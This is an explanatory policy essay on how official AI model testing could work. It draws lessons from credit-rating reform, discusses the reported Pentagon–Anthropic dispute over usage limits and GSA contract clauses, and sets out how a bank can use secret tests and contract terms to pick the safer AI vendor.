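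The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, and since 2013 national banks have had to judge credit risk for themselves. But funds' own investment rules still relied heavily on ratings, according to *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2024).

The agencies did become more cautious. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found lower ratings, more false warnings, and downgrades that gave investors less information than before. But the act also made the agencies easier to sue, and the economists attribute the change to the agencies protecting their reputations. The change is therefore poor evidence about the effect of removing ratings from the rules.

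From 2009, state insurance regulators used something closer to an official test, replacing ratings for mortgage securities with loss estimates from firms they hired. The same reform ended the requirement that insurers hold capital against unexpected losses on those securities. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, found that insurers then became much more likely to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade. A tester that issuers didn't pay was not enough to make insurers careful buyers, because they now had less capital at stake.

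A large bank investing in bonds could have analysed the mortgages behind a security, but most AI deployers could never analyse a frontier model, so an official test has less of their own checking to displace. Where deployers do check models themselves, the history of credit ratings is a reason not to give them a legal or financial benefit just for holding an approved model. It also suggests that a legislature could find it hard to revive those checks later by repealing the benefit.

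### When a buyer wants fewer safeguards

A powerful customer can also push a lab to relax its usage limits, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The president ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law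 was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The majority's reasoning has consequences beyond this dispute. A lab needs some control over a model after delivery to fix faulty behaviour or stop a dangerous use. If customers treat that control as a threat, a lab may sell them versions it can't correct.

GSA also proposed new purchasing terms soon after the break, when it published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes. An early version would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". By June, GSA had retreated from that demand, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

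In October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies get 40% off usage-based prices with no minimum purchase. So the company could still sell to civilian agencies despite its dispute with the Pentagon. A smaller lab that depended on one military contract might have given in to the Pentagon.

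A legislature can reduce this pressure by also applying the official baseline to model versions sold to the government. It can also bar agencies from penalising a lab for safeguards that the baseline requires. Neither measure would protect a restriction that goes beyond the baseline, which is what Anthropic was defending.

### How a purchaser can use an official result

Suppose a bank is choosing between customer service assistants from two vendors. The vendors used models from different labs, and both models have passed the regulator's test.

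The bank should accept the official findings on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because it has neither the expertise nor the access to repeat those tests. It should still read the tester's reasons as well as the verdict. It needs to confirm that the tester examined the version the product runs on, and check whether any result was inconclusive.

The bank then has to identify the errors that would hurt its own customers, such as failing to notice that a customer is reporting a theft. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 theft reports a year. An assistant built on model A misses 300 of them, one built on model B misses 200, and each miss costs the bank $5,000 in refunds. Model B saves the bank $500,000 a year, so it is the better purchase even if it costs $300,000 more. But the bank would buy A if it considered only whether each model had passed the regulator's test, or if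 the law excused it from refunding customers because its model had passed.

The bank needs a well-designed test to find this difference. If it chose theft reports at random, it would need about 39,000 for each model to have a good chance of detecting it. Suppose, however, that all the misses come from the hardest 1% of reports, such as those where the customer mentions the theft in passing in a long complaint about something else. A fails on 30% of these and B on 20%, so about 290 for each model are enough. The bank can collect that many in four months.

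It should run these cases through the finished product and keep them secret from both vendors. It should also control the testing software. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic retired one of its older models, as Zava points out. A customer that depended on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a replacement model.

The bank should tell bidders in advance that results above the official baseline will count. If safety is worth 30 points out of 100 and every approved model gets all 30, the score gives no vendor a reason to look for a safer model. Several contract terms can preserve that reason after the sale:

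| Term | What to ask for | How it affects the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A modest part of the fee depends on results in the bank's secret tests | It earns more from a safer model |
| Model changes | At least 30 days with both models, and a right to refuse the new one | It loses the upgrade if the new model is worse |
| Notice | Prompt warning of weakened safeguards that the vendor knew about or should have found | It cannot avoid the duty by not looking |
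| Indemnity | Payment for harm caused by the model, even if it passed the official test, up to several years' fees | It shares the cost of faults that the test missed |
| Exit | No minimum purchase and help with moving data | It can lose the customer |
| Publication | Permission to share test results with other buyers | A good or bad result affects more than one sale |

Only a small part of the fee should depend on test results, so that the vendor does not neglect errors the bank doesn't test for. The publication term goes further than the federal rules, since OMB requires only that contracts let agencies discuss vendors' test results internally.

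All these terms bind the vendor, so they affect the lab only if the vendor passes them on. The vendor can do this by making similar demands in its own contract with the lab, or by switching to a lab whose model does better in the bank's tests. A single bank's business matters little to a frontier lab, but a vendor that serves hundreds of banks has more influence.

Buyers can increase their influence further by testing together. If a set of secret test cases costs $400,000 a year to maintain, 40 banks could share it for $10,000 each, and a lab that did badly would risk losing all 40 as customers. Each bank should still add its own cases and decide what result is good enough. Otherwise the banks could come to rely on the shared score without checking it, as many investors did with triple-A credit ratings.
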